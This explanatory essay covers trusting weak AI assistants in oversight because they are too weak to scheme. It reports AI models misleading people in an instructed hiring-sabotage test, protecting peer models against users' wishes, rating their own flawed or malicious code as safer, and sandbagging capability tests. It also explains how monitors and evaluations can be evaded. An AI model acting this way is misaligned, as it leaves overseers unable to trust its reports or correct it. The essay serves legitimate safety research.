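# Weaker AI models as trusted assistants to human overseers, and the limits of trust based on inability

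## Why overseers want assistants that are too weak to deceive them

People who supervise advanced AI systems increasingly use other AI systems to help. The overseer, the person or team that judges whether an AI system's work and conduct are acceptable, often faces more output than anyone can read, or output on subjects the overseer does not know well enough. Research on *scalable oversight* looks for methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable systems, and giving the judge an AI assistant is probably the most obvious one. But the assistant is an AI system too, so somebody has to decide whether to believe it. One proposal is to use only assistants that cannot deceive strategically, so that the overseer can rule out deliberate deception without knowing anything about the assistants' goals.

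### How a judgement comes to rest on an assistant

Suppose an engineer has a week to decide whether to approve a 200-page technical report. An AI system that knows the subject better than she does wrote the report, which recommends new control software for part of an electricity grid and includes derivations, simulation results and several thousand lines of code. She asks another AI system, the assistant, to explain and criticise the report.

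The overseer starts with the assistant's summary and uses it to choose the thirty pages she will read closely. One of those pages has a derivation she cannot follow, so she asks the assistant for an explanation and gets one that makes sense to her. She can tell whether the explanation is consistent, but not whether it matches the derivation, because she still cannot follow the derivation itself. Then she asks for flaws. The assistant lists six, and when she checks them, she finds that four are real but minor and two are mistakes. She has no comparable way to check for flaws the assistant did not list. At the end of the week she signs because the assistant found nothing serious.

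The overseer made the decision herself, and every step she took was sensible. But if there was a serious flaw she would have missed on her own, the outcome depended entirely on whether the assistant could detect it and whether it reported it.

An assistant can summarise, explain, find flaws, search for evidence and check individual steps, and some of these kinds of help leave the overseer more exposed to deception than others. An alleged flaw or a retrieved document gives her a place to look, so she can often confirm it with little effort, though how much easier it is to check work than to produce it is disputed. She has to take a summary on trust, or a report that a search found nothing, because both are claims about material she has not read. When the assistant checks steps, she can inspect any step it marks as wrong, but she is again relying on trust when it marks a long run of steps as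 correct.

Refusing AI help would be hard to justify. The Polish news story *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (GeekWeek, November 2026) describes a test in which fifteen language models looked for methodological errors that researchers had planted in clinical trial papers. The best model found 96% of the errors. Human reviewers found 27% in the original 2008 test, though nobody had told them to list every error and many may have stopped at the first fatal one. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI-written reviews of scholarly papers with 134 human ones. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*.

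Overseers sometimes have no realistic alternative to relying on AI that might deceive them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had used. METR had AI do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and acknowledged in its public account that the AI agents it relied on were often unreliable. Like the engineer, but on a much larger scale, the investigators needed AI to find out what the agents had done and could not be sure that it was telling them the truth.

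### When the assistant is a copy or a sibling

An overseer checking a report written by an AI would naturally choose the best model available as an assistant. That may well be the model that wrote the report, in which case the check is circular because the model is reviewing its own work.

Having a copy of the author model check its report is circular if the model might be *scheming*, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. Suppose the author model schemes and has hidden a weakness in the grid software. A copy has the same weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model behaves) and presumably the same goals, so it would give the engineer a favourable verdict whether the report was sound or sabotaged. She therefore can't use the verdict to tell which kind of report she has. To give it any weight, she needs a separate reason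 to think that the model does not scheme, which is what she could not establish about the author.

A copy might expose the sabotage anyway, for instance because it fails to recognise the plan, but the overseer would be relying on luck. A model related to the author may not be neutral either. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested sometimes acted to protect another model, contrary to what users had asked for.

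Overseers can also end up relying on the model they are evaluating before anyone reads a report. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, and acknowledged the risk.

Much of this trouble remains even if no model is scheming. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk, and varied only whether the action appeared as the model's own earlier output or as something a user provided. Models rated the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, a model became five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. The bias largely depends on the format of the conversation, so a copy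 of the model that reads the report in a new session should avoid most of it.

Starting a fresh session does nothing about shared blind spots, however, and switching to another company's model helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a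 Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did clearly better on the same questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, quantify the information lost when judges' errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much statistical information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three competing companies, ρ was 0.56 on a standard set of preference questions, so the three judges carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. This figure measures the loss of independent information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. The judges were over 90% accurate, but they tended to make their errors on the same questions.

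A similar problem appears in reviewing papers, a task close to the engineer's. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. As Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports, the eight reviews combined did not mention 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Human reviewers can be wrong, and the comparison gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. Even so, that is a lot for eight reviewers to miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends the concern to AI systems that do safety research, because their results come from shared weights and methods and are therefore weaker evidence together than they appear.

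### Three grounds for trust

The engineer therefore needs a reason to believe her assistant, and that reason cannot depend on the model she is checking. There are roughly three such reasons.

The overseer might have evidence that the assistant has good goals. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this a trustworthiness argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a trustworthiness argument within it holds that the system reliably behaves as intended even though it could do harm. The evidence is good behaviour across many tests, plus some reason to expect that behaviour to continue. But a scheming model also has reason to behave well in tests. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how developers currently deal with this problem. It reports that an assessment found no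 dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and adds that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The evidence about goals therefore already depends partly on a claim about inability, which gets harder to make as models get stronger. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

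The assistant's design might also prevent it from having goals. A program that compares two files has no hidden agenda, and some people think the same is true of a language model trained only to predict the next word of existing text. Buck Shlegeris's *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023), an essay about sorting models by capability, describes this kind of argument as reasonable in a footnote, but doesn't endorse it for such language models. A reader objected that people in the training text often conceal their aims, so a model that learns to imitate them may also learn concealment. But the engineer wants an assistant that can explain and critique an unfamiliar derivation, and the more general an assistant is, the less its design alone can guarantee that it has no goals.

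The remaining ground for trust is inability. To scheme successfully, a model needs *situational awareness*, the ability to discover and use facts about itself, its training and its deployment, and *stealth*, the ability to pursue a hidden aim without anyone noticing under ordinary oversight. A model that lacks these skills will not succeed, whatever its aims. Confidence of this kind is called *inability-based trust*. Here, a *trusted model* is one that its overseers judge too weak to scheme successfully. An *untrusted model* is one capable enough that they cannot rule scheming out, though it may be perfectly well behaved.

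Inability is an attractive basis for trust because overseers can assess a model's skills instead of its motives. Nobody has a reliable way to determine a model's goals, but people test skills all the time. These tests can also go wrong, because they depend on *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, training or tools, and because a model might be *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. But these are measurement problems, and a developer can work on them without first determining what the model wants.

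Inability-based trust is also limited, because a model too weak to lie strategically can still be wrong and can repeat someone else's error with complete confidence.

### What the weakness costs

Clymer and colleagues also consider the case in which people rely on AI advisers to tell them whether other AI systems are safe. They require the advisers to judge at least as reliably as human decision-makers and to be trustworthy, meaning that they consistently give those judgements. The difficulty with the whole proposal is that an assistant too weak to deceive its overseers also lacks some of the ability that reliable judgement requires, so it can help them less.

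In practice, a model above some capability level, the *trust threshold*, no longer counts as too weak to scheme. An overseer who relies on inability therefore has to keep using older or smaller models, and the best assistant she can have is just below the threshold. The systems she has to check have no such limit, so the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between the trusted assistant and the untrusted model whose work it checks, can keep growing. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes the related point that arguments from inability will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, which leaves only arguments from trustworthiness.

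How much help an overseer loses by choosing a weaker assistant depends on the task. In the clinical-trials test that GeekWeek described, models with publicly available weights found 66–89% of the planted errors, compared with 96% for the best model. The weakest model still found just over half, about twice the human rate. These results are encouraging, but people planted those errors in papers by other people, and a much stronger system's work may contain kinds of flaws that a weak model cannot recognise. Kim and colleagues also found that an AI judge working from its own knowledge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever it would have erred. A weak assistant is therefore likely to raise false alarms as well as miss real flaws.

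One advantage of weaker models is that they seem to make different mistakes from stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones, against roughly 0.4 among the frontier judges. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.88 to 3.83, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better, at 93.3%, but on a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel outperformed every other panel. So a weak checker can improve a panel in ways that another strong one would not, but whether this makes up for its lower accuracy depends on the task.

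### Wentworth's objection and the replies

Some researchers think using AI systems to check AI systems is the wrong plan from the start. The best-known statement of this view is John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022). The title comes from a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens, who wrote that using unreliable software to correct unreliable hardware was like asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth applies the comparison to plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate, or a roughly aligned AI helps design its successor.

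He argues that every plan meets problems nobody foresaw, and that a good plan leaves room to notice them and recover. In his view, that room is missing when one AI oversees another. People turned to AI assistance because "we can't notice the relevant problems without it", so if the assistant fails, nothing remains to reveal the failure. He adds that a mayor of Tokyo who cannot find a flaw in the scheme should still reject it, because failing to think of a flaw is poor evidence that there is none.

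Several commenters on the essay pointed out that Mickens was joking. Engineers do build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Data centres store several copies of their data, and aircraft-style safety systems have redundant processors vote. If one component fails with probability p and an independent checker fails with probability q, both fail with probability pq, which can be very small. Wentworth answered that error correction in computing rests on a mature mathematical theory, and that alignment has nothing like it. Another commenter disputed the independence assumption, because disk failures are mostly random, whereas a capable AI system with the wrong goals would steer towards the cases its checkers miss. The measurements of correlated error also count against multiplying the probabilities, even when there is no hostile intent.

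Another reply was that an extra check cannot hurt. If the overseeing AI can only raise an alarm, its failure leaves people no worse off than they would have been without it. Wentworth objected that this holds only when the safeguard does not itself raise the chance of failure. The commenter had already conceded that it could do so if people overestimated the protection and took more risks. This is a realistic risk when an AI assists human judgement, because an engineer who has a summary that reports no problems reads fewer pages herself.

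Another commenter proposed starting the chain with something harmless, an ordinary Tokyo policeman. He would help produce a slightly stronger policeman, who would help produce a stronger one still, until one of them reported that the next would really be a Godzilla. Wentworth thought that a hundred links gave a hundred chances to break. The reply was that many interlocking chains can survive a broken link. Neither side had evidence, and the exchange leaves open how large the capability gap between links can safely be.

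One commenter in the thread, explaining the pessimists' position, said that they reject relying on AI systems that are "aligned-because-they're-insufficiently-powerful" to contain a powerful unaligned one. This is also trust based on inability, but containing a powerful AI is a more demanding task than advising a person. Wentworth conceded that AIs serving as research assistants are "basically not a Godzilla plan", because a human in the loop can catch what goes wrong. That seems right where the human can catch it, as with the six flaws that the engineer looked up, but it is much less convincing for the pages she never read.

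In an informal conversation after the essay appeared, Wentworth accepted that weak AIs can give some help with alignment research, but doubted that AIs harmless enough to trust could give enough. He thought doubling researchers' productivity would probably not determine whether alignment gets solved, because people will either solve it or miss by more than a factor of ten. The other participant largely agreed with that, but thought safe AI systems might be able to do 90% or more of the work.

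## How a model is shown to be too weak to scheme

*Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* proposes that overseers measure how good each model would be at scheming and trust the ones that are too incompetent to think it through. In 2023 Shlegeris considered this more or less the only reasonable conservative strategy, and he knew of no fundamental technical obstacle to the measurement. The measurement has turned out to be harder than that suggests, partly because weak models can mislead people quite well when told to, and partly because a capable model could fail the test on purpose.

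### A quiz on strategy and self-knowledge

The test Shlegeris had in mind is a multiple-choice quiz. Some questions would cover strategy, such as how an AI with hidden aims should behave when people are watching. Others would cover the model's own circumstances, such as how many training updates it goes through, what share of its users want help with Python, and how much of its code people read before running it. The testers would fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on some of the questions and their correct answers. Then they would score it on questions it had not seen.

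A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token comes from a single run through the network, called a *forward pass*. People can read whatever the model writes along the way, so it has to work out any secret plan inside a forward pass. The quiz tests this kind of reasoning because the model also has to choose each multiple-choice answer inside a forward pass. If it cannot pick the right strategy after training on similar questions, with the options in front of it, it is very unlikely to devise one silently and unasked. A common worry about capability tests is that someone might later get much more out of the model by giving it better tools. Shlegeris thought this worry did not apply here, because tools do not help with thinking that has to stay inside the network. Based on talking to GPT-4, he suspected it would do fairly badly on the quiz.

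One reader objected that a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, could spread its planning over many forward passes. Shlegeris agreed that his argument fails if models have private scratchpads. This matters more now that leading models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes scheming that is visible in what a model writes, scheming written in obfuscated form, and scheming done without writing anything an overseer can see. The quiz only covers reasoning that fits inside a forward pass. For a model that reasons at length in text, the tester also has to show that someone reading the text would notice scheming.

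Another reader doubted that scheming takes much skill. A model that wants to get through testing could misbehave very rarely, which takes little more than a rough idea of how often people check. The reader said GPT-4 could almost come up with this strategy without writing out any reasoning. The reply was that a model too weak to pass the quiz might have all the necessary knowledge and still be unlikely to assemble it into a plan. That is plausible, but it depends on what occurs to a model unprompted, which a quiz does not measure. The same reply placed GPT-4 quite close to a conservative threshold, much closer than GPT-3. If that is right, the threshold falls among models that look very weak today.

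The objection that models may learn concealment from human text also applies to the quiz. The commenter gave the example of employees, who routinely seem a little more devoted to their employer's goals than they are. A model could absorb this habit without being able to answer any questions about why people have it, so a low quiz score does not show that a model is honest. At most it shows that the model will not adapt its dishonesty cleverly to whoever is checking, which ought to make the dishonesty easier to find in ordinary testing. In reply to a different comment, Shlegeris treated AIs that cause harm without planning to as a separate problem and attributed less than half of the total risk from AI to scheming.

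### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm

"Too weak to scheme" can mean two things, and Balesni and colleagues keep them apart by splitting the risk into three factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(harm, if it does)

A claim of *scheming inability* is that the model cannot scheme at all. To scheme, it would have to realise that someone with opposing goals has power over it through oversight, realise that it should respond by biding its time, evading the oversight or changing the other party's goals, and then carry out that response. A claim of *harm inability* is that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it.

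Harm inability depends on the model's job. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with superhuman powers of persuasion, which it cannot use if its only output is a classification. An adviser, by contrast, explains things to a person and recommends what to do. The main danger is that the person decides badly, and a model may not need much ability to cause that. Trust in a weak adviser therefore has to rest mainly on scheming inability.

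Scheming inability has a gap of its own. Someone could train a model to carry out a harmful plan that it could never have devised, so an overseer also needs evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data. (A weak model can also inherit unwanted behaviour from a stronger one that helped to train it.)

### Google DeepMind's argument

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives a complete inability argument and reports tests meant to support it. The argument goes roughly as follows.

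1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs at least basic situational awareness, because it has to understand its deployment to choose a strategy that works there.
2. It also needs the stealth of a top human, which they set at the 95th percentile of human ability.
3. The model lacks at least one of these.
4. So it could not cause severe harm even if it had the wrong goals.

An analogy with employees supports the stealth premise. Companies review code and monitor their systems, and in the past this has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If overseers watch AI systems at least as closely, and if AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter, an AI would have to be as skilled as those people to do the same. Under the argument, a schemer needs both abilities, so showing that a model lacks one of them is enough.

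Five tests measure stealth. In each, the model has an official task and a secret side task, which it must pursue without alerting an automated monitor. In one, it works as a personal assistant and must conceal its own sabotage. In another, it handles customer-support tickets under rules that a separate system checks only occasionally. Two involve getting forbidden information into emails that a monitor may scan, and the last concerns a hiring decision. Eleven other tests measure situational awareness. In these, the model typically runs as an agent on a simulated computer and cannot finish its task until it notices a restriction on itself that it was not told about. The instructions explicitly tell the model to pursue the side task or finish the assigned one, so the tests measure its ability, not whether it would do such things uninstructed.

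Each model made 50 attempts at each test. To pass a stealth test, it needed a higher success rate than the better half of the people who tried it or, on tests with a numerical score, a median above that half's average. A threshold at the 95th percentile of people would have suited the argument better, but some of the human samples had only five people. To pass a situational-awareness test, the model had to succeed in more than 20% of attempts. The argument fails only if the model passes at least 80% of the tests in both groups, which means at least four of the five stealth tests and at least nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests. Phuong and colleagues call these constants "inevitably somewhat arbitrary".

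None of the seven models came near both limits. The best result on stealth was 2/5, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best on situational awareness was 3/11, by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. On four of the awareness tests, no model succeeded even once. Lowering the pass mark for awareness from 20% to 10% would have raised the best result only to 4/11, and raising the mark to 40% would have lowered the best result only to 2/11.

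The margin is thinner on some tasks than in these totals. On the task of concealing their own sabotage, most models scored below 20 out of 100, but Deep Think scored 65, compared with an average of 76 for the top human testers. Deep Think also succeeded in at least 70% of its attempts on two of the awareness tests. Phuong and colleagues expected models to improve at situational awareness soon. They were also less confident in the results for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models, because they tested those models with prompts they had tuned for the Gemini models.

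All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have replaced them. This makes the results more useful to an overseer looking for a trusted model, because older, smaller models are the ones she would consider.

### The hiring experiment

One of the five stealth tests closely resembles an adviser's job. People chose between job applicants with help from an AI assistant that was secretly instructed to make them pick the less qualified one without noticing. For comparison, human researchers played the saboteur for another group. Almost all of the participants who had no assistant (33 people) or an assistant with no secret instruction (39) chose the right applicant.

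| Saboteur | Participants | Chose wrongly | Chose wrongly and suspected nothing | Grew suspicious, whatever they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 56% | 45% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 109 | 46% | 43% | 17% |
| Human researchers | 34 | 35% | 32% | 32% |

People with a hostile assistant chose wrongly in 35% of cases when the assistant was human and in up to 56% when it was a model. Flash, the smaller and weaker of the two models, did at least as well at sabotage as Pro. The differences between the saboteurs' success rates were not statistically significant. Phuong and colleagues read the transcripts and saw no obvious difference in strategy between the two models.

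The experimenters had not expected either model to do so well. The transcripts did not suggest great cunning, since the models still made blatant mistakes. The human saboteurs did worse partly because they lied more and got caught, which ended about 12% of their attempts. The rest of the gap is mostly due to the models' speed. People stop waiting for a slow assistant, so it has less influence. When the experimenters delayed Pro's replies, its rate of unnoticed success fell by 8 percentage points, which accounts for most of its lead over the humans. They concluded that people under time pressure are surprisingly easy to influence, and that an assistant that answers quickly and knows more than they do is well placed to influence them.

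Flash passed one of the five stealth tests, the hiring test, and one of the eleven situational awareness tests. By DeepMind's rule it is nowhere near dangerous, yet more than half of the people it tried to mislead chose wrongly. The rule treats the hiring test as one in five because it is meant for models that might do severe harm inside a company, where a schemer has to get past many obstacles. An adviser has to get past only the person it is advising, which complicates any plan to use weak models as advisers.

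The experimenters told Flash to scheme, so the result does not show that it would do so on its own. But an overseer who trusts a weak model can now rely only on its never forming such a plan by itself, because she can't assume that it would fail if it tried. A weak model's attempts may be easier to spot, since people grew suspicious of Flash about twice as often as of Pro. However, the samples are small, and 11% of Flash's participants were suspicious and still chose wrongly. The engineer with the grid report has a week to think, which is longer than the participants had, but she knows less about the derivation she is asking about than most people know about job applicants.

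She can take little reassurance from the awareness tests here. They mostly measure whether a model discovers hidden facts about the computer it runs on, but a request for advice already shows the model that a person is relying on it. Phuong and colleagues found that models succeeded much more often when told about the relevant settings. Before that, the models had mostly failed to notice what was restricting them, but they could act on this information once they had it.

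### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports a review of the argument using a safety-engineering method in which reviewers try to defeat every claim. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the argument independently, then drew up their own list of ways an AI could cause severe harm, searched for counter-examples to each premise and built rival arguments. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and a chance for it to comment on a draft. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard of a deployment decision, which is severe for a research paper.

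The reviewers weighed the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth of top humans on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation that this holds in real deployment. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. By their count, nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file, which leaves about three distinct tests. Each covers a single session, so none would detect awareness that builds over weeks in a system with memory. They thought only two of the stealth tests gave meaningful support, and they counted the hiring test as weak evidence against the claim. They also thought the hiring test measured persuasion more than stealth, which may be a fair complaint about a stealth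 test, but persuasion is the ability that matters most in an adviser.

Their counter-examples challenge the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change that nobody had tried to hide got through ordinary controls and caused severe harm.

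These incidents make the premise look doubtful, at least for models with access to important systems. Both were accidents, so they may be beside the point if the premise covers only harm through scheming, which is the subject of DeepMind's argument. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves adopted as a mark of severe harm. But a schemer who wanted to cause a failure like CrowdStrike's would need to get only one plausible-looking change past a reviewer, and nothing in the employee analogy shows that only the top 5% of people could do that. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid huge unauthorised positions, which is a closer case because he meant to deceive. An adviser with no access to important systems has to work through the person it advises, so the hiring experiment is the more direct challenge there.

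### Failing on purpose

The reviewers' other main objection is that the argument is circular. A model might be *sandbagging*, or failing the tests deliberately, and Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that they took no measures against this. To sandbag, a model would have to work out that it is being tested and that a low score serves its aims, which takes the same awareness that the tests are supposed to detect. Anyone who treats a failure as proof of weakness is therefore assuming that the model is weak. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues had already suggested that a developer can sometimes rule out sandbagging by arguing that the model is incapable of it, but they noted that this doesn't work when the test is for the abilities that sandbagging requires.

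A weak model and a strong model that hides its ability both almost always fail a capability test. A failure therefore rules out only a strong model that was trying to pass, and doesn't change the relative odds of the other two possibilities. These can still be told apart, but only with evidence other than the test score.

Some of the evidence can come from general knowledge about the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a sandbagging model would struggle to keep its scores on the smooth trend set by smaller models, or to fail hard questions more often than easy ones in the usual way. Small models do seem bad at failing on purpose. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when instructed to underperform on multiple-choice questions, largely ignored the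 content and favoured certain positions in the list, with 58% of its answers on options E and F. As a result, one traditional check misses these models. Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking look for scores below chance, because avoiding the right answer requires knowing it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favour certain positions instead of avoiding the right answer.

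*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about a test's consequences can be enough to make models underperform, without any training in deception. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) showed that a strong model can pass for a weak one if trained to copy a weaker model's answers. One team prepared five models, two of which held back on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those two. Using transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not holding back. Readings of internal activity looked the most promising of these methods, but they vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception, according to an overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural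 interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

### Training the model to try

Shlegeris's answer to all this was that the testers know the quiz's right answers, so they can train the model to give them. He expected models to find it very hard to sandbag under those conditions. He was relying on a broader hypothesis that Carlsmith (2023) sets out, but is unsure about, in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, they can get it to do the task with existing training methods.

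Carlsmith's main doubt concerns tasks that people can check but cannot do. Suppose that only someone who had hacked a certain computer could make a blue banana appear on its screen. A tester who knows nothing about hacking can see whether the banana is there. But if the model produces only failed attempts, the tester has no success to reward and no example to show the model. The hypothesis is much more likely to hold for tasks that the tester can demonstrate because, as Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains, training on good examples brings a model up to the level of the examples or the highest level it can imitate, whichever is lower. On a quiz with a correct answer key, the examples are perfect, so only the model's own ability limits its score.

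Recent experiments bear this out fairly well. After the failed detection exercise, Taylor and colleagues let the second team train the models, and a single correct demonstration of the test restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. The team still classified only two of the five correctly, because training sometimes also improved models that had not been holding back. Those errors hardly matter to an overseer who is sorting models by ability, because she needs to know how good a model can be, not whether it was hiding anything. If training makes a harmless model look slightly too strong, she only loses a candidate. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tried the harder case of recovering an ability without examples to imitate. They trained models to hold back on biosecurity and AI-research tasks, then tried to recover the ability by reinforcement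 learning. The models resisted, but the ability quickly returned when the experimenters fine-tuned them on example solutions.

In both studies people had made the models sandbag, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than one that has its own reasons to hold back. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes growing evidence that frontier models already sandbag, so this difference may soon matter in practice. The demonstrations also have to match the test, since Taylor and colleagues found that training the models on tasks where they had not been holding back did not help.

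The reply therefore works much better for the quiz than for DeepMind's tests. A multiple-choice question has one known answer and takes one step. In the DeepMind tests a model acts over many steps, and by the middle of a task it is responding to its own earlier actions rather than to anything in the training examples. Balesni and colleagues leave open whether an advanced model could notice this difference and go back to underperforming. Redwood Research adds that training may fall short for more ordinary reasons, such as too few examples or a model that does best with methods no human demonstrator would use. Training on examples of successful stealth would also teach the model some of the skills the tester hopes it lacks, so the tester would have to train a copy and delete it afterwards.

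## How the trust threshold limits an assistant's ability

An overseer who tests models for scheming ability has to decide which scores are low enough to trust. Wherever she sets this threshold, she may trust a model that can scheme because the test missed part of its ability, or she may reject a model that can't scheme and end up with a weaker assistant than necessary. Lowering the threshold reduces the risk of trusting a model that can scheme, but it also makes her reject more harmless models.

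Suppose a stronger assistant that cannot scheme is worth B more to her than the next one down, and that she loses L if the stronger one can scheme after all. If p is the probability that it can, trusting it pays only when

(1 − p) × B > p × L, that is, when p < B / (B + L).

If deception would harm the overseer 99 times as much as the extra help would benefit her, p has to be below 1%. This threshold is strict, because a model that is able to scheme may not do so. Someone who knew how likely the model was to have bad goals could scale L down, but inability-based trust was appealing because it didn't require estimating that likelihood.

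The probability p depends on the overseer's evidence as well as on the model. The engineer with the grid report might have to reject a harmless assistant only because nobody had tested it properly.

### What a safety margin costs

Tests miss some of a model's ability, so a careful overseer leaves a margin for error. In a simple example with invented numbers, usefulness and scheming ability both grow with general ability, a model can scheme once its general ability passes some level, and the best models double in ability every four months. If a test might miss half of a model's ability, the overseer can trust only models that test at up to half the dangerous level, so her assistant has to be about four months older than a perfect test would allow. If the test might miss three quarters, the assistant has to be about eight months older. Usefulness and scheming ability may not grow together so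 closely in practice. Still, the less an overseer can rely on a test, the older her assistant has to be, and better elicitation would let her use a somewhat newer one.

One advantage of an older model is that people have used it for longer. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A model from 2024 has years of such use. That should lower p somewhat, though years without a major incident are weaker evidence about a model that would misbehave only when nobody could catch it.

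### Google's threshold and the Gemini models

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, formally sets a threshold of this kind. A model reaches the *Stealth and Situational Awareness* level when it knows enough about its deployment, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that without further safeguards Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model can reach the level either because it has become stronger or because the evidence of its weakness is no longer convincing.

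Google's policy applies inability-based trust to models that reach none of the framework's levels, deeming their risk acceptable because they should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to serious harm. Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google's case has to rest on safeguards or on the model's propensities. Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research, and adds safeguards where it finds that risk unacceptable. It can also accept a model that it judges very unlikely to have dangerous propensities.

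Google also leaves a margin by setting alert thresholds slightly below its more severe capability levels, so that a model does not cross one of those levels unnoticed between assessments. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a further margin to account for the limits of the company's tests and threat models. When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached one of these levels, it applies the safeguards anyway.

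Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational-awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached the misalignment levels then in force, which were exploratory and have since been replaced by the April framework. Its scores were no better than the best Gemini 2.5 scores, although it did better than the Gemini 2.5 models at machine-learning research tasks. General ability may have grown without any gain in scheming ability, or the tests may be too coarse to detect such a gain.

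Either way, the result is a year old. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its model descriptions, lists many newer systems, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card dates from October 2026. A pass under the old levels in 2025 doesn't give us reason to think today's best Gemini models fall below the new level.

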